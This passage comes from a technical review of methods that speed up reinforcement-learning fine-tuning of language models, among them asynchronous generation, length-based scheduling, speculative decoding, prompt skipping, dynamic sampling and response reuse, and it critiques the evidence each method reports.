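which doesn't depend on the order of its terms, and because the same weights generated every response. This holds only with one update per batch. If PPO makes several updates from different parts of a batch, the order of arrival can affect which responses go into which update. The software must also be able to compute an advantage before the batch is complete. GRPO needs only the other responses in the group, but an algorithm that normalises rewards over the whole batch would have to wait.

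A step now takes about as long as the slower phase, rather than both phases combined, so the largest possible speed-up is 2 times, which requires both phases to take equally long. If generation takes 71.8% of the step, as in Chen and colleagues' measurements, the limit is 1/0.718, or 1.39 times. Developers can get closer to 2 by giving generation more of the processors. Lu and Luo typically used a 4:1 split in favour of generation.

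They compared their system with their own synchronous version, in which one group of processors always waits for the other. The speed-up was 1.92 with an 8-billion-parameter model, and 1.28 and 1.66 in two settings with a 32-billion-parameter model. Compared with verl, which avoids this waiting by time-sharing, the speed-up was 1.24 for the smaller model and 1.61 for the larger one in the setting they could compare.

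In the same setting, accuracy on a mathematics competition was 67.5% with early starting and 70.0% without it. The test had only 30 problems with eight attempts at each, so chance could easily explain the gap.

### Scoring partial responses and deferring slow ones

*OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar overlap to scoring and adds a way to avoid waiting for stragglers. Its main experiments train Qwen models with PPO on Stack Exchange questions and answers, using a learned reward model. This setup is closer to ordinary RLHF than that of most work on fast generation.

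OPPO sends each response to the reward model in chunks. While the policy writes one chunk, the reward model processes the previous one and keeps the results in its own KV cache. The reward model still scores the response after the last token, but by then it has only the last chunk left to process. Chunks of about 500 tokens worked best. With 100-token chunks, the processors lost time switching between models, and with chunks of 1,000 or more, less of the two models' work overlapped.

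Streaming doesn't change the update, because the policy gradient depends only on the finished responses, their probabilities and their advantages. The policy generates the same response whether or not the reward model has started processing it. The reward model's results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so processing the response in pieces gives the same final score.

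For a batch of $B$ responses, OPPO's other method starts generating $B+\Delta$, updates the policy on the first $B$ to finish, and carries the rest over to the next step. In the earlier example of 512 responses, starting 26 extra would end generation in the first step after about 3,800 tokens instead of 10,000.

This does change the data. The first $B$ responses to finish are shorter than a random sample, so long ones arrive in later updates. A deferred response also comes from more than one version of the policy. If the old version wrote the first $k$ tokens and the new version wrote the rest, the response had probability

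$$\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{\le k}\mid x)\;\pi_\theta(y_{>k}\mid x, y_{\le k})$$

of appearing, which generally differs from $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. In one run, 21.5% of responses were deferred, nearly all of them by a single step.

Yan and colleagues measured how long training took to reach the same reward, 4.17 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5.12 for the 3-billion-parameter one.

| Method | 7B, minutes | 3B, minutes |
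|---|---|---|
| TRL (baseline) | 4,300 | 13,000 |
| Streaming only | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| Deferral only | 2,700 | 6,300 |
| Both | 2,300 | 5,200 |

Streaming and deferral together made training 1.9 and 2.5 times as fast, but deferral, which changes the data, saved much more time.

The baseline was plain TRL, which was also about three times slower than OpenRLHF in Hu and colleagues' test. When comparing OPPO with stronger systems, Yan and colleagues report only the time per step, which was 100 seconds for OPPO, 110 for AReaL, and 120 to 125 for verl. A developer who already uses verl might therefore expect OPPO to be about 1.2 to 1.26 times as fast.

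Rewards were nearly the same throughout training with and without OPPO, and average scores on five benchmarks differed by less than half a point. But those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and no person or independent judge compared the answers.

The number of extra responses, $\Delta$, changes during training according to the trend in the reward. The paper's formula raises $\Delta$ when the reward is rising, but its pseudocode lowers $\Delta$. Anyone reproducing the method would have to find out which version the experiments used.

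### Scheduling by length

Several other systems deal with stragglers by rearranging the responses. They differ in whether they finish every response in the batch before the update.

*Seer* finishes every response in the batch. It divides generation into chunks so that an unfinished response can move to another processor. It also uses the lengths of a prompt's finished responses to predict which prompts will produce long ones, and starts those early so that a very long response doesn't begin when everything else is nearly done. The order of generation doesn't affect what the policy writes, so the training data are unchanged. But starting long responses early helps only if some responses have to wait for a free slot. If every response can start at once, the longest one still determines when the batch finishes.

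Gholipour and colleagues' *TAILROLL* also moves responses between processors while the policy is writing them. The new processor receives the text so far and rebuilds its KV cache in a single pass, which took about a tenth as long per token as writing the text. Moving other responses away from a straggler's processor speeds up the straggler, because each pass has fewer responses to handle. The policy's weights stay the same, so this part of the method leaves the data unchanged.

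TAILROLL's second method stops a straggler once at least three other responses in its GRPO group have finished, and excludes the partial response from the loss. The number of responses it stops in a step is capped at 5% of the peak number running at once. The excluded responses are always long, so the policy learns less from long answers than it otherwise would.

On competition mathematics with a limit of 8,192 tokens, moving responses alone shortened generation by 12%, stopping stragglers alone by 25%, and the two together by 24%. The full system shortened it by 34% when the limit was doubled, and by the same amount on the other task in which responses ended naturally. When Gholipour and colleagues replayed fixed response lengths, generation ranged from 4% faster to 1% slower, because the longest response usually still determined the total time and the rule for stopping it rarely applied.

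With a 5% limit, stopping stragglers did not lower the reward. In a 300-step run, the final reward was 0.763 with TAILROLL and 0.761 without it. But with a 10% limit on the mathematics task, the reward fell below the baseline and generation took 9% longer. Gholipour and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and they did only one training run per setting on that task.

*RollPacker* (2025) uses tail batching, which collects the slowest responses and handles them in a separate step. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the system starts 25% more prompts than it needs and ends the step when enough have finished. The unfinished prompts go into a queue, and when the queue holds a full batch, one long step processes them. With these settings, every fifth step is a long one. This changes the training data, because four updates in five use mainly short responses and the fifth uses long ones.

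Xu and colleagues also tested their own implementation of RollPacker. Generation took 655 seconds per step on average, compared with 397 for BubbleSpec and 572 for ordinary verl with the same model in their main experiments. The longest responses in RollPacker's short steps were much shorter, but BubbleSpec was faster in most steps. Xu and colleagues attribute this to BubbleSpec's speculative decoding and to the extra work in RollPacker's larger batches. RollPacker's long steps took far longer than BubbleSpec's, which raised RollPacker's average. These results come from a competitor's implementation tested on a single model, so they are limited evidence of how RollPacker performs on the tasks it was designed for.

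### What sorting does to an update

*SortedRL*, by Zhang and colleagues, shows how much the mix of responses can matter. The system loads several batches of prompts together and trains on responses in the order they finish, so the updates move from short responses to long ones. It loads no new prompts until it has used all the current ones. After each update, the on-policy mode discards unfinished responses and restarts them with the new weights, while the partial mode continues them from where they stopped.

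Every token in on-policy mode comes from the latest policy, but discarding long responses and restarting them makes long responses underrepresented in the updates. Suppose a prompt leads to a long response half the time, and the system discards a long first attempt and tries once more. The response used in the update is then long only a quarter of the time, because both attempts have to be long. Further restarts would make long responses even rarer.

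Discarding unfinished responses also wastes work. On-policy mode cut idle capacity from 74% to 6%, but useful tokens per second rose by only 7.6%, compared with 39.5% in partial mode.

Sorting can also change the advantages. Reinforce++, the algorithm in the logic-puzzle experiments, compares each reward with the average for the whole batch. An ordinary batch containing a long wrong answer also includes short correct ones, but a sorted batch would contain mostly other long answers, so the same response can receive a different advantage. GRPO's advantages would not change as long as each group stays together, but successive updates would still use different kinds of prompts.

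Moderate sorting seemed to help. With it, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters reached the same score on the puzzles using 41% fewer responses. When the system kept loading new prompts and always trained on the first responses to finish, the score leveled off at less than half of what ordinary training reached. Loading eight batches at a time also made the results worse.

The mathematics results are less clear. On-policy SortedRL solved 23.3% of AIME 2024 competition problems, compared with 19.7% for the baseline, but it solved fewer grade-school problems, at 92.0% compared with 95.2%. The baseline also made four updates from each batch of responses, while SortedRL generated new responses for each update, so some of the difference probably comes from fresher data.

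Sorting by length carries an additional risk in RLHF. If the reward model favours long answers, each batch's average reward will rise and fall with the length of its responses. An algorithm that uses that average as its baseline would partly cancel the bias towards length, but it could treat the same response as good in one update and bad in the next.

### How speculative decoding works

Speculative decoding can generate several tokens per pass, whereas the scheduling methods all generate one. A drafter, which uses less compute than the policy, proposes the next few tokens. The policy then processes them all in one pass, as it would a finished response, to compute its own probability for each. The software goes through the draft in order, keeps tokens until it rejects one, and replaces that one.

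The rule for keeping a token ensures that the draft has no effect on the distribution of the responses. Let $q(x)$ be the drafter's probability for token $x$ and $p(x)$ the policy's. The software keeps a proposed token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

The chance that the drafter proposes $x$ and the software keeps it is therefore $\min(p(x),q(x))$. Whenever $q(x)$ is smaller than $p(x)$, the token appears too rarely, and the shortfall is $\max(0,p(x)-q(x))$. These shortfalls add up to exactly the probability of a rejection, $R$. After a rejection, the software picks a replacement with probability $\max(0,p(x)-q(x))/R$, so overall

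$$P(x)=\min\big(p(x),q(x)\big)+R\cdot\frac{\max\big(0,p(x)-q(x)\big)}{R}=p(x).$$

For example, suppose the next word in the explanation of the blue sky is either "scatters" or "bends". The drafter gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the policy gives 60% and 40%. When the drafter proposes "scatters", the software keeps it three-quarters of the time, so it appears with probability 60%. The software always keeps a proposed "bends" (20%) and replaces every rejected "scatters" with "bends" (another 20%), so "bends" appears with probability 40%, and both words match the policy's probabilities.

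The responses won't match those of an ordinary run word for word, because the software uses its random numbers differently. But they come from the same distribution, which is what matters for the update. A poor drafter makes generation slower without making the responses worse.

### When does drafting save time?

Suppose the software keeps each draft token with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others, and the drafter proposes $\gamma$ tokens at a time. Every check yields at least one token, since the software either replaces a rejected token or, if it keeps the whole draft, adds one more from the policy. The expected number of tokens per check is

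$$\tau = 1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots+\alpha^\gamma=\frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}.$$

With 80% acceptance and four draft tokens, this gives 3.4 tokens per check. At 50% acceptance, it gives only 1.9.

The saving also depends on what drafting and checking cost. If an ordinary pass takes time $T_p$, a drafter pass $T_q$ and a check $T_V$, then, as *EfficientRollout* sets out,

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{\tau\,T_p}{\gamma T_q+T_V}.$$

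Suppose a drafter pass takes a tenth as long as an ordinary pass. With a small batch, reading the weights takes most of the time, so checking five tokens takes hardly longer than generating one. The speed-up is then 3.36/1.4, or 2.4. With a large batch, the cores are already busy, and checking five tokens could take five times as long as generating one. The speed-up would then be 3.36/5.4, or 0.62, so generation would be slower than without the drafter.

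An H100 reaches that limit at about 295 tokens per pass. With five tokens to check per response, 59 responses are enough to reach it. Speculative decoding is therefore most useful near the end of a batch, when only the longest responses are still being generated.

*EfficientRollout* uses the number of responses still running to estimate how much drafting would speed up generation, and turns drafting on only when it should help. Drafting stayed off for just the first 6–11% of decoding steps, but those steps had the largest batches. With a 14-billion-parameter model, constant drafting made generation 3.8% slower, while the full system, which also adjusts the number of draft tokens, made it 17.1% faster.

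### Drafting for a policy that keeps changing

A drafter for a finished chatbot can stay the same for months. But in RLHF the policy changes after every update, so a drafter that matched it at the start of training will gradually propose more tokens that the software rejects. Developers have tried several ways to keep the drafts up to date.

Chang and colleagues' *SRT* stores earlier responses to the same prompt in a tree. It finds the longest match there for the most recent text of the current response, then proposes the continuation that followed most often as a draft. Drafting this way takes very little compute, but the prompts have to come up repeatedly. It would suit a run like Lanchantin and colleagues', where each request came up about 48 times. A new prompt has no earlier responses to draw on, although *SRT* also adds the other responses in its group to the tree as the policy writes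 them.

In BubbleSpec, processors that finish early start on the next batch's prompts with the current weights. After the update, the system uses those partial responses as drafts, so it doesn't need repeated prompts. It never trains on the drafts directly. Each drafted token is already fixed, so its draft probability $q$ is 1, and the system keeps it with probability $p(x)$, the probability the updated model gives that token.

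*Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) describes TLT, a system that uses idle processors to keep training a small draft model. This training stops whenever the main run needs the processors. Developers can also use the draft model with the finished model.

At the start of each step, *EfficientRollout* makes its drafter by copying the policy with most of the weights stored in 4-bit precision. The copy is never more than one update behind, and making it took 1 to 3 seconds. The full-precision policy still checks every token, so the rounding doesn't affect the training data.

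The table compares measured results. Its figures for a trained drafter come from *EfficientRollout*'s own version of that approach, not from TLT.

| Study | Source of drafts | Policy | Tokens per check | Generation time | Step time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Earlier responses | Qwen2.5-1.5B, PPO | – | −52% | −34% |
| | | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | – | −52% | −39% |
| Xu and colleagues | Idle processors | Qwen3-1.7B | 2.2 | −45% | – |
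| | | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | −30% | – |
| *EfficientRollout* | Trained drafter | Qwen2.5-14B | 2.2 | −9% | −3% |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | +37% | +26% |
| *EfficientRollout* | 4-bit copy of the policy | Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | −24% | −16% |
| | | Qwen2.5-14B | 7.4 | −17% | −11% |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3 | −11% | −7% |

Gaining more tokens per check did not necessarily save more time. The software accepted over 95% of the 4-bit copy's tokens, but generating each one required a pass through the copy, which has as many weights as the policy. BubbleSpec gained only about two tokens per check, but looking them up took almost no time. It also needed a faster attention program for checking several tokens at once. Without that program, generation with the smallest model took 295 seconds, barely less than the 306 seconds it took without speculative decoding.

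Reusing earlier responses may not always work as well as in Chang and colleagues' tests, which used only a small model. *EfficientRollout* tested a different method, which reuses an earlier response from its beginning, and found that it made generation 2–5% slower. SRT can return to stored text after a mismatch, which may explain some of the difference. SRT's plan to write additional drafts on idle processors has been tested only in simulation, and the savings in the table don't include it.

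The poor results for trained drafters aren't conclusive either. Iso and colleagues used one to make generation 1.77 times as fast in the run described earlier. *EfficientRollout* suggests that such drafters need training on responses like those in the actual run, and its own drafter may not have had enough of this training.

These experiments used mathematics problems, often with responses thousands of tokens long. Everyday requests in RLHF may have more acceptable ways to word an answer, so drafts from stored text would match the model's output less often. Short responses would also leave less time to write drafts on idle processors.

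The savings from different methods won't simply add up, because many of them use the same idle time. If a scheduler defers the stragglers, speculative decoding has fewer small batches to speed up. If the scheduler spreads stragglers evenly over the processors, BubbleSpec has less time to prepare drafts for the next step.

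## Can training manage with fewer new responses?

Speeding up generation still means producing every response, including the many that barely improve the policy. Developers can also generate fewer responses by training on old ones again, skipping prompts from which the policy probably has nothing left to learn, or sampling fewer responses to easy prompts. These methods change the data the policy learns from, so they save time only if the policy reaches the same quality without many extra training steps.

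### OPTune: rewriting the lowest-scoring responses

OPTune, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to RLHF with a reward model. Iterative online DPO normally replaces the pair of responses to every prompt in each iteration. OPTune replaces only some of the pairs:

1. Rank the prompts by the reward of their current responses.
2. Have the latest policy write two new responses to each prompt in the lowest-ranked fraction, $\rho$.
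3. Keep the existing pair for every other prompt.
4. Train on all the pairs, then rank the prompts again.

With $\rho=0.5$, the policy writes half as many new responses. It still trains on every prompt, so the update takes as long as before.

Chen and colleagues chose low-scoring prompts because those seemed to have the most room for improvement. When they compared two successive iterations of ordinary online DPO, the lower-scoring half of the prompts accounted for 68.6% of the gain in reward.

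Some of this may be regression to the mean. The policy samples its responses at random, so some prompts rank low only because it happened to write two poor ones. Their scores would tend to rise on a second attempt even if the policy had learned nothing, and the scores of lucky prompts would tend to fall. Suppose the policy really improved by 0.43 points on every prompt, while luck added 0.16 points in the lower half and took away 0.16 in the upper half. The lower half's share of the gain would then be

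$$\frac{0.43+0.16}{(0.43+0.16)+(0.43-0.16)} = 68.6\%.$$

Luck would have this effect if scores had a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts and chance accounted for only a tenth of the variance. Generating the responses again with an unchanged policy would have measured the effect, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

Ranking prompts by reward also assumes that scores for different prompts are comparable. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't force all prompts onto one scale. If a good limerick scored 1 and a mediocre recipe scored 4, OPTune would keep regenerating the limerick. A single network scores the responses to all prompts, so the scores are probably somewhat comparable, but it is unclear how much.

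### Weighting pairs by the reward gap

Ordinary DPO ignores how far apart two scores are. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each pair's loss by a weight that grows with the gap:

$$L_{\text{wDPO}} = \sigma\big(\beta_2\,[r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)]\big)\; L_{\text{DPO}}.$$

The chosen response always has the higher score, so the weight lies between 0.5 and 1, and no pair can have more than twice the weight of another. With $\beta_2=1$, a gap of 2 points gets a weight of 0.88 and a gap of 0.02 gets 0.505.

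That correction is mild. If the reward model's probabilities are accurate, people would prefer the rejected response 49.5% of the time when the gap is 0.02. Across many such pairs, the pushes in the right and wrong directions would nearly cancel at the start of training, leaving 1% of the full effect. Pairs with a gap of 2 would keep 76%. The two kinds of pair therefore differ in useful information by a factor of about 76, but their weights differ by a factor of only 1.7.

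### Does OPTune preserve quality?

Chen and colleagues used 48,000 prompts and started from a version of Zephyr-7B trained to follow instructions by supervised learning. After one iteration with new responses to every prompt, they ran three more with different values of $\rho$. They also trained policies with the same number of new responses but chose the prompts at random.

In the main test, GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts from the LIMA dataset with those of Zephyr-7B-beta, a model trained offline. Policies that rewrote 50% or 70% of their responses did about as well as those that rewrote all of them, and better than those that chose prompts at random. The weighted loss also did better than ordinary DPO.

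The other automatic tests show less benefit from ranking the prompts. The last column averages four benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Responses rewritten | AlpacaEval | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta, offline | – | 13.20 | 56.63 |
| Full regeneration | 100% | 15.43 | 56.82 |
| OPTune | 70% | 16.45 | 57.65 |
| Random choice | 70% | 15.39 | 57.27 |
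| OPTune | 50% | 15.63 | 56.91 |
| Random choice | 50% | 15.28 | 57.31 |

When the policy rewrote half of its responses, OPTune was 0.35 points ahead of random choice on AlpacaEval and 0.40 points behind on the benchmarks. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 15% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and none of the differences among the online policies is clearly larger than chance could produce. Chen and colleagues write that reusing a random half of the responses significantly harmed instruction-following in early experiments, but in this comparison it lowered the AlpacaEval score by only 0.15 points.

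They also asked eight student volunteers to compare answers to 50 prompts. OPTune with $\rho=0.7$ won 23.4% of comparisons against full regeneration and lost 25.0%. Against random choice, it won 24.1% and lost 14.8%. Chen and colleagues report 200 ratings for each comparison, but every percentage would then be a multiple of 0.5, and three of these four are not. The percentages against random choice fit 54 ratings, or a multiple of 54. If there were 54, OPTune won 13 and lost 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

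The evidence for reusing some old responses is therefore stronger than the evidence for choosing them by reward. The evidence for reuse is still limited, because full regeneration scored only 2.2 points above the offline model on AlpacaEval, so a loss of quality from reuse would have been hard to detect.

Even the full-regeneration baseline trained on responses up to 375 updates old, because one pass over 48,000 prompts in batches of 128 takes 375 updates. Reused pairs were at least one pass older. OPTune's reference model is the policy from the previous iteration, so every pair regains its initial weight in the DPO gradient when a new iteration begins. A prompt that stays near the top of the ranking can therefore push the policy towards the same old response several times.

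The reported speed-ups of 1.27 and 1.56 leave out the first iteration, in which the policy generated new responses to every prompt. With that iteration included, the speed-ups over all four would be 1.19 and 1.37.

### Before generation: skipping prompts

Most later methods use GRPO with an answer checker, where a group provides no training signal if every response in it gets the same score. These methods are usually compared with dynamic sampling, which generates responses to extra prompts and discards the groups without signal until the batch is full. GRESO and MoPPS try to predict which groups will lack signal and avoid generating them.

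Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Act Only When It Pays*, based GRESO on a pattern they saw while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Over 90% of the prompts that gave no signal in one pass through the data had also given none in some earlier pass. GRESO therefore skips a prompt with probability

$$P_{\text{skip}} = 1-q^{z},$$

where $z$ is the number of times in a row that the prompt has just given no signal. If $q=0.5$, the probability is 50% after one such result and 87.5% after three. GRESO never rules a prompt out completely, because about 20% of the prompts that had once given no signal became useful again.

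GRESO adjusts $q$ during training so that about a quarter of the groups it generates have no signal. It keeps one value of $q$ for prompts the policy always solves and another for prompts it never solves, and it tries the unsolved prompts more often because the policy may learn to solve them. On eight H100s, training took 88.3 hours with GRESO, compared with 178.0 hours with dynamic sampling.

Liu and colleagues used a simpler rule in their tool-calling experiments, where up to 80% of prompts gave no signal. They skipped prompts that the policy had answered correctly every time in the last one or two passes. For most of training, more than 80% of such prompts remained fully solved in the next pass.

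MoPPS estimates each prompt's success rate instead. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, represent the estimate as a beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. It starts as $\text{Beta}(1,1)$, which treats all success rates as equally likely. If the policy then gets $s$ of $k$ responses right, the distribution becomes

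$$\text{Beta}(1+s,\;1+k-s).$$

Six correct responses out of eight give $\text{Beta}(7,3)$, with a mean of 0.7. Later results update the distribution in the same way, but older ones gradually lose weight because the policy keeps changing.

Before each step, the software draws a random value from every candidate prompt's distribution and selects the prompts whose values are closest to 0.5. The randomness gives prompts with little history a chance of being selected. The predicted difficulties had a rank correlation above 0.5 with the measured ones. A version that measured difficulty once before training and never updated the estimates worked well at first but became less accurate later.

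MoPPS also helped PPO when each prompt had only one response, so there were no groups of responses to compare. Accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 62.3% to 69.1%. This suggests that prompts of medium difficulty do more than avoid tied scores.

Both methods change the mix of prompts. As Gholipour and colleagues explain in their survey, if prompts normally appear with probability $d(x)$ and a rule keeps them in proportion to $w(x)$, the policy trains on

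$$\tilde d(x) \propto w(x)\,d(x).$$

The policy then learns less from very easy and very hard prompts, and it may get worse at the easy ones without anyone noticing. Occasionally returning to those prompts reduces that risk but doesn't restore the original mix of prompts.

### During generation: stopping when there is enough signal

Developers can also keep every prompt and vary the number of responses. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called AR3PO. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, then four more if none is correct. It wrote an average of 6.95 responses to prompts it had mostly failed to solve and about four to those it usually solved. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall average was 5.7, compared with GRPO's fixed eight.

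Stopping early cut the number of responses by 29% compared with plain GRPO, but it cut generation time by only 20%, from about 250 seconds per step to about 200. This is probably because the second set of responses can't begin until the first is complete, so a step can involve waiting twice for the slowest responses.

The rule also makes some easy prompts less useful. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, the first four responses almost always include a correct one, so the group stays at four. All four are correct 66% of the time, and the group then gives no training signal. With eight responses, all of them would be correct only 43% of the time.

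For hard prompts, stopping on success makes the policy look better than it is. If its true success rate is $p$, the expected share of correct responses in a group is

$$p+\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)^4.$$

The first term comes from the initial four responses and the second from the extra four, which the policy generates only if the initial four are all wrong. At a true success rate of 10%, the expected share is 13.3%. GRPO uses this share as its baseline, so the advantages are also slightly off.

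Gholipour and colleagues describe another approach, VIGOR, which generates a few trial responses to each prompt, then generates most of the remaining responses for prompts whose rewards vary. On mathematics, VIGOR reached a target quality with 2.3 times fewer responses.

### After generation: dynamic sampling

Dynamic sampling generates more responses per step, so it reduces the total only if training needs far fewer steps. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as part of a version of GRPO for long mathematical reasoning. The method keeps a group only if it contains both correct and incorrect responses, and generates more groups until the batch is full. If 56% of groups are mixed in this way, as in Bay and Yearick's calculation for groups of eight, the policy must generate about 1.8 times as many responses per step, and if only 20% are, five times as many.

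Adding dynamic sampling to DAPO's other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. Yu and colleagues found that total training time barely changed, because training needed fewer steps and generation time depended mostly on the longest responses. Responses could run to 20,480 tokens, which left plenty of idle capacity to generate extra ones while the longest finished.

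With shorter responses, the extra generation is harder to hide. In Zhang and colleagues' AR3PO experiments, with a limit of 3,072 tokens, dynamic sampling doubled generation time from 250 to 500 seconds per step. If generation takes 71.8% of an ordinary step, doubling it makes the step 1.72 times as long. The policy would then need to reach the same quality in 42% fewer steps for training to take the same total time.

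The table shows why the choice of baseline matters when judging whether a method saves responses. The new methods are MoPPS (Qu and colleagues), GRESO (Zheng and colleagues), and AR3PO (Zhang and colleagues). Each entry gives the number of responses and the average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

| Study and policy | Plain GRPO | Dynamic sampling | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, 1.5B | 737,000; 48.6% | 2,933,000; 52.0% | 737,000; 51.8% |
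| Qu and colleagues, 7B | 287,000; 59.3% | 1,147,000; 62.4% | 287,000; 62.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7B | – | 13.1 million; 57.8% | 6.3 million; 57.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | 4,096 per step; 42.2% | 12,288 per step; 42.9% | 2,900 per step; 43.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 8B | 4,096 per step; 26.5% | 12,288 per step; 27.8% | 3,400 per step; 27.8% |

MoPPS generated a quarter as many responses as dynamic sampling and as many as plain GRPO, but it reached higher accuracy than plain GRPO. Part of that gain may come from avoiding the collapse that plain GRPO suffered while training on these mathematics problems. GRESO probably generated more responses than plain GRPO would have. Over 70% of its groups had a signal, so filling a batch could take up to 1.4 times as many responses. Only AR3PO generated fewer responses per step than plain GRPO.

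*Reinforce-Ada* (2025), which proposes another way to vary the number of responses, criticises dynamic sampling for favouring prompts of medium difficulty. With groups of eight, dynamic sampling keeps 99% of groups for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, but only 8% for one that it solves 1% of the time. However, the groups it removes would have contributed nothing to GRPO's update anyway. If $m$ of $B$ groups have a signal and $g_i$ is the weight change from group $i$, then, without a KL penalty,

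$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{all}} g_i = \frac{m}{B}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{kept}} g_i\right).$$

Removing groups that have no signal makes the average gradient larger but doesn't change its direction. The preference for medium difficulty therefore comes from GRPO itself, and dynamic sampling mainly reduces noise by including more groups with a signal in each update. GRESO and MoPPS also skip some groups that would have had a signal.

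Dynamic sampling does not always help. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, in a test with groups of eight responses, dynamic sampling increased the training objective but not the accuracy, and made each step require more compute. The paper's explanation is that dynamic sampling can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave only poor ones. But DAPO's rule keeps or removes whole groups, so the test may have used a different version of dynamic sampling.

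### After generation: training on a subset

PODS also selects responses after the policy has written them, but it does so to shorten the update. In *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025) generate $n$ responses to a prompt and train on the $m$ whose rewards have the greatest variance. They prove that this subset always consists of some of the highest-scoring and some of the lowest-scoring responses, so PODS can find it quickly by sorting the responses by reward. If responses are scored only as right or wrong, PODS takes half the subset from each end of the ranking.

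For example, suppose the policy generates 64 responses to a problem that it solves 10% of the time, and trains on 16 of them. About six will be correct, and PODS keeps all six along with ten wrong ones. A random choice of 16 would include only one or two correct responses.

PODS reached plain GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times as fast in six settings. Selecting for variance also worked better than selecting at random in a grade-school mathematics test on one processor. That comparison is stronger evidence for PODS's selection rule than OPTune has for its own.

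But PODS doesn't reduce the number of responses generated. In the tests on a single processor, it typically generated 64 responses per prompt, compared with 16 for plain GRPO. In the tests on eight processors, both methods generated the same number, and PODS saved time by training on a quarter of them. Under Chen and colleagues' conditions, where training takes 28.1% of the time, training on a quarter of the responses would make the whole step at most 1.27 times as fast. PODS is better suited to Liu and colleagues' tool-calling runs, and they adopted it because updates took longer than generation.

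The selected responses no longer represent what the policy usually writes. In the example, 38% of them are correct, although the policy's success rate is 10%. GRPO calculates advantages from this subset, so the baseline is also too high. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes training behave as if it were off-policy, even though the current policy wrote every response.

### Reusing old responses

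Apart from OPTune, the methods above use each response only around the time the policy generates it. AR3PO also stores correct responses from earlier steps. If all the new responses to a prompt are wrong, it replaces one of them with a stored correct response to the same prompt.

With eight responses, the rewards then change from all zeros to a single 1 and seven zeros. The old response gets an advantage of 2.65 and each new response gets −0.38, so the group provides a training signal again. In later training, AR3PO reused responses this way for about 10% of prompts, and the share of groups without a correct response fell from about 30% to below 20%. Reuse had almost no effect during the first pass through the data because there were hardly any stored responses.

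The old response came from an earlier policy, so its importance ratios should have that policy's probabilities in the denominator. These ratios can become extreme as the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues compared this standard correction with two alternatives on the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Use of the old response | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train on it, with the earlier policy's probabilities in the ratio | 41.8% |
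| Train on it, with the current policy's probabilities in the ratio | 42.8% |
| Use its reward to compute advantages, but do not train on it | 43.1% |

The standard correction did worst, slightly below plain GRPO's 42.2%. Using the current policy's probabilities is more stable but biased, because every ratio starts at 1, as if the current policy had written the response. If the earlier policy gave a token a probability of 20% and the current one gives it 1%, the correct ratio is 0.05, so a ratio of 1 gives the token 20 times the weight it should have.

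The last option avoids importance ratios for old text, but it only lowers the probability of the new wrong answers. It doesn't directly raise the probability of the correct one, so the lost probability may go to other wrong answers.

Replay buffers extend this idea to whole groups. Gholipour and colleagues describe POPO, which replaces groups that give no training signal with stored groups and corrects for the change in policy. POPO matched methods that generate extra responses, and it used about 30% of their generation budget. Other methods limit the age of stored responses or stop using them once the policy has changed too much. The survey found no comparison of replay with skipping prompts at the same generation budget, so it is unclear which saves more.

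Developers can also make more updates from each new batch before discarding it, as PPO often does. *When to Stop Reusing* (2026) warns that when answer checkers provide the reward, heavy reuse moves the policy too far from the one that generated the responses and severely harms performance. It proposes detecting the start of that decline so that training can move on to new responses in time.

### Would these rules work with a reward model?

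OPTune is the only method described in detail here that has results with a learned reward model. The results for GRESO, MoPPS, AR3PO, DAPO and PODS come from training with rule-based rewards, mostly for mathematics. Yu and colleagues chose rule-based rewards for DAPO because policies can exploit a reward model's errors. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper about writing tasks without checkable answers, describes dynamic sampling but still defines it in terms of right and wrong responses.

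Reward models rarely produce exact ties, so almost every group would pass DAPO's test. Developers would need to set a minimum difference in scores instead. They would also need to define a good enough response for AR3PO and success for MoPPS. Qu and colleagues suggest using a threshold to turn graded rewards into successes and failures, but a single threshold for all prompts would have the same problem as OPTune's ranking, because scores for different prompts may not be comparable.

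One possible solution is to count a response as a success if it scores higher than a fixed reference response to the same prompt. This uses only score differences within a prompt, which the Bradley-Terry model defines. MoPPS would then favour prompts on which the policy beats the reference about half the time.

GRESO, MoPPS and the reuse of stored responses in AR3PO also require prompts to come up repeatedly, so they don't suit a single pass through a large collection of user requests. AR3PO's stopping rule and PODS can work the first time a prompt appears.

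PODS could use graded scores without any change, and RLHF developers already do something similar by training on the best and worst of four responses. But the highest- and lowest-scoring responses may not be the most useful for training. In Xiao and colleagues' DPO experiments, training on pairs of the best and worst responses gave slightly lower win rates than training on less extreme pairs.

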